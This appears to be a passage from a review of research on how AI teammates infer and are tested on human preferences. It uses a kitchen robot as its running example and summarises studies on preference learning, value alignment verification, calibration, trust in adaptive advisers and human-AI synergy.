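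Most research on learning from comparisons has a person judge what an AI does alone. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, extended it to teams, where each plan also includes the person's part. The AI must therefore be told, or predict, what the person would do, and a poor prediction can make the comparison misleading. For example, suppose the robot shows the cook two clips. In one, the robot fetches the bowls while a simulated cook wanders off. In the other, the robot stands still while the simulated cook serves the soup. The real cook will choose the second clip because the soup gets served, and the robot may learn to stand still.

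The problem disappears if the person follows one fixed plan and the AI knows it. Bhambri and colleagues call this case Specified Orchestration and treat it as a rough upper limit on how well an AI can learn from comparisons in a team. In simulated driving and movement tasks, the AI learned much worse when it didn't know the person's plan or when the plan kept changing.

A fixed plan may also suit people. Twenty people played a game in which they cooked and delivered soup with an AI. When they had to adapt to the AI during the game, half of them finished the job by ignoring it and working alone. When they followed a plan set in advance, everyone succeeded, and they reported less frustration and mental effort. A robot that will work with the same cook every evening could therefore use a few comparisons to settle the division of work before they start.

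### Sketches, phrases and marks on a map

In some jobs, people find it easier to point or draw than to describe what they want. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, built a system called RINAO for people who direct drones in mountain searches. An operator can draw areas on a map, add simple phrases such as "go west of the field", give priority to features such as trails, and mark points to visit or avoid. The system combines all of these into a value for every square of the map:

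value = θ · φ + δ · ψ

The features φ describe how close the square is to things already on the map, such as trails and streams. The features ψ describe how well the square fits each of the operator's phrases. The weights to infer are θ and δ.

Each kind of input has a different role in the calculation. A phrase adds a new feature, so the operator can express a preference about something the builder left out. The kitchen equivalent is a cook who says "no celery" to a robot whose features don't include celery. A priority changes the prior. The weight on an ordinary map feature starts at an average of 0, the weight on a phrase at 1.5, and the weight on a priority at 6. The marked points are the evidence. If s = exp(value) / (1 + exp(value)), the probability that the operator marks a point as one to visit, rather than avoid, is:

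P(visit) = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

The 0.9 allows for mistakes by keeping this probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so one misplaced mark can change the odds between two sets of weights by at most a factor of nine.

Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, used RINAO to plan a search of 39 square kilometres for a missing hiker. They also drew flight paths, which the researchers used as input to a standard IRL method from 2004. Higher values are better in the first four rows of the table, and lower values in the rest.

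| Measure | RINAO | IRL from flight paths |
|---|---|---|
| Match with features the expert listed freely | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Match with the expert's ranking of given features | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Agreement with the expert's choices between paths | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Value of the expert's own best path, relative to the computed best | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Error in the value of 21 locations | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| Computing time | 1.74 s | 13.97 s |

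The gain in speed is large, and RINAO needed only 1.6 per cent as many map points as the flight paths contained. It is much less clear that RINAO inferred the experts' preferences more accurately. The differences in the second, third and fourth rows weren't statistically significant, and the difference in the first row was significant but tiny. The error for the 21 locations was significantly lower, but the researchers divided each squared error by the method's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a method that reports more uncertainty gets a lower error for the same mistake.

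The experts used the system in very different ways. One marked 190 points and another marked six. To keep the drone in the southern valley, some drew a no-fly zone over the northern valley, some told the drone to go inside the southern valley, and one told it not to go inside the northern valley. Two experts found it confusing to have several ways to give the same direction.

Of the features RINAO couldn't represent, the experts most often cared about peaks and ridges. An operator can draw round a ridge and tell the drone to go there, but the new feature covers only the area drawn, so the system won't learn from it that the operator wants to search other ridges too.

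## Testing whether a partner has understood what people want

Suppose a kitchen robot gets out the right bowl on nine evenings in ten. It may have worked out which dish the cook wanted, or it may only have learned that this cook makes soup on weekdays. The cook may also have made a salad because the robot had put out the salad bowl. The success rate is the same in all three cases, so a builder needs several measures that fail in different ways.

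| Measure | How a robot could do well without understanding the cook |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the cook's actions | It copies the cook's habits |
| Match to the cook's stated or known preferences | It has the right estimate but doesn't act on it |
| Team performance | The robot or the cook does nearly all the work |
| The cook's own judgement | It is pleasant, predictable or easy to control |

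### What each measure can miss

Predicting actions is the easiest of these to test, because each prediction can be checked against the cook's next move. But the cloned model in Kim and colleagues' road-crossing study predicted pedestrians best without estimating what any of them wanted. A robot can also correctly infer that the cook wants soup and still predict the cook's actions badly because it has a poor model of the cook's habits.

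Comparing the robot's estimate with the cook's real preferences is more direct, but the size of the error in the numbers can mislead.

| | Soup | Salad | Dish the robot prepares for | Loss to the cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cook's own rewards | 10 | 9 | – | – |
| Robot A's estimate | 20 | 2 | Soup | 0 |
| Robot B's estimate | 9.4 | 9.6 | Salad | 1 |

Robot A's numbers are much further out, but it gives the better help. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, therefore judge a robot by what its strategy π is worth to the person. If R is the person's reward function, the robot is aligned to within ε when, in every state s:

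V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

The first term is the highest score under R that anyone could achieve from that state, and the second is the score the robot's strategy achieves. This definition applies to one environment at a time. If the onions run out and a trip to the shop takes 3 points off the score, robot A will go, because it rates soup 18 points above salad. The cook rates soup only 1 point above salad, so would rather have the salad.

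An experimenter working with real people has to either assign their preferences or ask about them. Assigned preferences may not affect people the way their own would, and people's answers don't always match their choices.

Team performance measures something people care about, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, point out that in most Overcooked kitchens, one player can make soup alone while the other stands idle. People may also make up for a partner that doesn't adapt to them, so a good score can hide the partner's weakness.

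Biswas and colleagues propose measuring cooperation by counting the times one player's action makes the other's possible, as when the robot puts an onion on the counter and the cook picks it up. This handover counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the players aren't just passing it back and forth. When they paired recent Overcooked agents with people and with models of people, they found few constructive handovers, and teams with high scores did not always make more of them. This is good evidence against using the score as a measure of cooperation. But counting handovers doesn't measure understanding, because a robot that has correctly inferred that the cook wants to work alone should make none.

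### Changing the kitchen

The most informative test lets the robot infer a preference in one setting, then changes the setting so that different preferences call for different actions. For example, the new setting could require the robot to act differently for a cook who wants organic onions than for one who wants a short walk.

| | Wants organic onions | Wants a short walk |
|---|---|---|
| First kitchen, organic onions on the near left shelf | Goes left | Goes left |
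| First kitchen, a few evenings with the onions swapped | Goes right | Goes left |
| New kitchen, organic onions in the cellar and ordinary ones on the table | Goes to the cellar | Goes to the table |
| Best help in the new kitchen | Fetch onions from the cellar | Pass an onion from the table |

The test has six steps:

1. Find out what each cook wants without using the robot, by asking them or by giving an actor instructions.
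2. Let the robot watch in the first kitchen, including the evenings with the onions swapped. Without those, the two cooks behave identically.
3. Stop the robot from learning and move everyone to the new kitchen. Tell the cooks where the onions are, because a cook who ignores the cellar may not know what is in it.
4. Record the robot's prediction before the cook moves, then let it help.
5. Score the prediction and the help separately. A robot may predict the trip to the cellar and still pass the cook an ordinary onion.
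6. Repeat the test with a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the plates, and with a cook the robot has never met. The plates shouldn't affect its estimate, and it shouldn't assume that the new cook shares the old one's tastes.

Developmental psychologists have long used a version of this test. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, five- and nine-month-old infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand went left again, to the bear, than when it went right to the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to keep reaching for the same toy rather than the same place.

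*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test for machines. The test shows a model a shape moving to the same one of two objects eight times, with the objects in roughly the same places each time. The objects then swap places, and the test shows two endings, one in which the shape moves to the same object as before and one in which it moves to the same place as before. The model passes if it rates the first ending as less surprising, which it would do half the time by guessing.

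Gandhi and colleagues tested two behaviour-cloning models and a model that predicted the next video frame. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) added a model that infers each shape's preferences and how efficiently it moves.

| What the model had to expect | Bayesian inference | Cloning, simple network | Cloning, recurrent network | Video prediction |
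|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shape follows its preferred object | 99.7% | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| A new shape may have other preferences | 99.2% | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| A shape may settle for the other object if it can't reach its favourite | 99.7% | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |

The simple cloning model did worse than chance on the first task because it had learned to predict that the shape would go to the same place. The two recurrent models mostly predicted that it would go to the closer object. All three had done well on their training tasks, one of which showed shapes repeatedly going to a preferred object right beside them. Testing them on more examples like those in training would therefore not have revealed these failures.

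The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their model on the assumptions that the benchmark tests, such as that agents have lasting preferences between objects. They also gave it the exact positions of everything instead of video. The result shows that a preference carries over to a new layout once a model represents it correctly, but not that a network would learn to represent preferences from recordings. The models also didn't have to help anyone.

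Brown and colleagues wanted a test with a few questions that would work for any robot, much like a driving test. They prove that two carefully designed environments can be enough to check a robot's alignment across an infinite family of others, if the tester can observe the robot's whole strategy in both. The proof assumes that the robot always acts optimally for some reward function. Real robots also make mistakes, so a builder should expect to need more than two environments.

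A tester who can only ask which action the robot would take can't establish exact alignment, partly because the robot may be indifferent between actions. A robot that values soup and salad equally may pick the soup bowl when asked and the salad bowl the next day. Asking which of two complete plans it prefers, and allowing it to answer "neither", would reveal that indifference.

### Checking the probabilities

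The robot uses its probabilities to decide whether to ask or act, so the builder needs to test them separately. A robot is *calibrated* if the goals it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. To check this, the builder records the robot's most probable dish and its probability each evening before the robot does anything, and later asks the cook which dish they had wanted at that moment. Using the dish the cook made instead would overstate the robot's accuracy, because some cooks go along with its guess.

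Suppose 190 evenings give these invented results.

| Probability the robot gave its best guess | Evenings | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| 80% | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

This robot is overconfident. If its 80 per cent confidence were accurate, it would usually be right between 72 and 88 times in a hundred, so 63 is too low to be bad luck. Six right out of ten would have been only weak evidence of overconfidence.

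The error matters most in the last row. With the earlier payoffs for bowls, a robot that is 95 per cent sure fetches one without asking, but it is right only 75 per cent of the time, so it should have asked.

The cause may be that the robot's β is about 2.6 times too high. When soup and salad are equally likely at the start, the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to β. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and 63 per cent means 1.7 to 1. The logarithm of the first is about 2.6 times that of the second, and the other rows of the table give similar ratios. Before lowering β, the builder should check that the robot isn't counting the same evidence twice, which would produce much the same results.

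A calibrated robot can still be useless. If half of all dinners are soup, a robot that predicts soup with 50 per cent probability every evening is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help it choose which bowl to fetch. Repeating the check in the changed kitchen is also useful, because a robot that is calibrated at home may be far too confident there.

### Whether people trust a robot that learns

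These checks don't show whether people notice or value being understood. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 12 engineering students, who guided a simulated soldier through a town in search of gunmen. At each of 40 sites, an AI adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot first protected the soldier's health but took time, and the students could decide how much each mattered.

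The adviser estimated that balance by Bayesian IRL. Its human model assumed that a person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust t, and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann rule. If q is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action anyway:

P(follows the advice) = t + (1 − t) × q

The more people trust an adviser, the less it can learn from their agreement. Suppose the adviser recommends the armoured robot, which someone who cares mostly about health would choose nine times in ten and someone who cares mostly about time would choose twice in ten. With trust at 0.8, the first person follows the advice with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.84. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares mostly about health by only 1.2, while a refusal divides them by 8.

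Each student did one mission with each of three advisers. The first assumed that the student's priorities were the same as its own. The second learned the student's priorities and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third learned the student's priorities and based its advice on them. In a questionnaire after each mission, students reported significantly more trust in the third adviser than in either of the others. Their average trust ratings during the mission were significantly higher for the third adviser than for the first, but not significantly higher than for the second.

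Including the second adviser makes this a good design. It had much the same information as the third, so the difference in the questionnaire results comes from using the estimate, not just having one.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reported two larger experiments with the same task. In one, 30 students worked with advisers whose starting assumptions came from earlier participants. In the other, 24 students worked with advisers that started with no information about what people wanted, as in the first study. These 24 may include the original 12, so this may not be a separate replication. The performance score weights the health and time remaining by each student's stated priorities.

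| | Doesn't learn | Learns but doesn't use it | Learns and uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting assumptions** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting information** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
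| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting to each person raised trust only when the adviser would otherwise have started from a poor guess. Neither difference in team performance was statistically significant. When the starting guess was good, students were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser in future than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and Shi suggest this was because the adaptive adviser's advice was harder to predict. Most of these students cared more about health than time, so a good guess about the average student was close for nearly everyone. Cooks' priorities probably differ more. According to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which also simulated the task, shared priorities matter for trust mainly when the overall risk is high.

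Trust is an indirect sign of understanding. People follow advice to do what they were going to do anyway, and may trust the adviser more for it, even if the adviser has never improved on their own choices.

### Whether people like a partner that scores well

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment testing whether people prefer whichever AI partner helps them win. The 241 participants played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and may only give each other a few limited hints. Each person played four games with one AI and four with another, drawn from eight types. They then rated each partner on statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and whether it understood their intentions.

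Siu and colleagues compared the total rating with several measures. All except the first come from games between AIs, so a builder could collect them without recruiting people. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The second column leaves out an AI that played at random, which people rated lowest.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating | Without the random player |
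|---|---|---|
| Final score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with a range of other AIs | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| How closely one player's moves are linked to the other's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Excluding the random player, the final score accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings (the square of the 0.20 correlation). The best measure accounts for about 11 per cent, so none of these measures could replace a human study. Visible blunders seem to have lowered ratings. Players could press a button to mark a move as questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses after an AI played a card were for cards it had enough information to identify as unplayable.

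Everyone in Hanabi wants the same thing, so these ratings can't show whether an AI would notice a partner who wanted something else. They show that a builder shouldn't treat how much people like an AI and how well the team performs as interchangeable. It would also be sensible for a kitchen study to report answers to "the robot understood what I wanted" separately, instead of combining them with answers about trust and predictability as Siu and colleagues did.

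### Letting people set the partner's behaviour

People may not want a partner to infer their preferences if they can choose how it behaves. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked partner whose behaviour depends on a few adjustable weights. During training, the weights varied at random and the partner earned extra reward for behaving in line with them, so one network learned many styles of play. A person could then choose a setting (encourage, discourage or neutral) for each of two jobs, putting onions in pots and delivering dishes.

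In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens. In each kitchen they played three rounds with an AI partner whose settings they could change, three with one whose fixed settings they could see, and three with one whose settings were hidden. They chose a partner for the tenth round, and most chose the one whose settings they could change. They also rated that partner as more effective and more enjoyable than the others when the scores were the same. Being able to change the settings, rather than having them hidden, raised a partner's effectiveness rating slightly more than serving one extra dish did.

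People wanted control for reasons beyond making more soup. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a wish for a predictable partner. People may also have wanted to keep one job for themselves, perhaps because they enjoyed it.

The experiment didn't include a partner that inferred people's preferences, so it can't show that settings are better than inference. Settings are practical for two jobs but much less so for everything a cook might care about. The two approaches also combine well, since a robot could propose settings based on what it has seen and let the cook change them. It should then stick to what the cook chose. When people had picked the settings themselves, their ratings depended more on whether the partner followed those settings. A robot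 that overrules the cook because it inferred something different is therefore likely to annoy them more than one that never offered a choice.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

If a language-model agent can correctly say what its partner wants or knows, that is weak evidence that it will use the information. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests answers and actions on the same tasks. Two or more agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, can't enter every room and can send only a few messages. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what the others know. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they had all the information, so a failure shouldn't be due to trouble with doors or furniture.

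Seven models attempted each task three times. The averages over the seven models were as follows.

| | Questions answered correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, single attempts | 45% | 5% |
| Hard tasks, all three attempts | 16% | 0% |
| Standard tasks, single attempts | 19% | 19% |

Part of the gap between answering questions and completing tasks comes from how the researchers made the tasks. A language model wrote new tasks from examples, and for the hard set 90 per cent of the examples were tasks that leading models had failed to complete. This selects more for failures to act than for failures to answer. On the standard tasks, where 80 per cent of the examples were such failures, the gap disappears on average, and some models acted better than they answered. Gemini-Pro completed 39 per cent of the standard tasks and answered 28 per cent of the questions. This suggests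 that a model can be better at either acting or answering, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

Of 40 failures the researchers examined closely, 37 were breakdowns in coordination. In one, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had put the object on the wrong one. A kitchen robot would make the same mistake if it could say that the cook didn't know the lettuce had run out but still let the cook start a salad.

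EnactToM tests what agents infer about each other's knowledge, not their preferences, and stronger models have come out since. Its method is easy to apply to preferences, though. A builder can ask the robot which dish the cook wants, separately record which bowl it fetches, and count the evenings when its answer and its choice of bowl don't match.

### Finding out who did the understanding

When a team does well, the person may have done most of the understanding. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 11,008 answers by 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while chatting with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 56 per cent right, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. After allowing for the difficulty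 of the questions and people's abilities, working with GPT-4o raised a person's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. The gap between the models was 32 points when they worked alone and about six when each had a human partner.

The study also measured theory of mind, but the human's, not the AI's. A language model scored how far people's messages seemed to take into account what the AI knew and could do. People with higher scores did better with an AI but not detectably better alone, and when someone's score rose from one question to the next, the AI's replies tended to improve too. The evidence for the first result is fairly thin, since the range of plausible values for the difference only just excludes zero. The study is also observational, and as Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge, someone who writes a clear, complete question will get a better reply whether or not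 they were thinking about the AI's state of mind.

This doesn't show that either model understood its partner. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people did most of the adapting, not the AI. Researchers who gave the robot that infers preferences to one group of cooks and an ordinary robot to another could therefore mistake a difference between the cooks for a difference between the robots.

A better test has every cook work with several versions of the same robot, in varying order. One version infers the cook's preferences, one has the same skills but relies on its prior, and one knows the dish from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study had a similar range, from no helper to a human expert. If dinner takes 30 minutes with the prior alone, 26 with inference and 22 when the robot knows the dish, then inference saves 4 of the 8 minutes that knowing the dish would save. Better inference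 could save at most the other 4. If the cook still finds 22 minutes too long, the problem is the robot's cooking.
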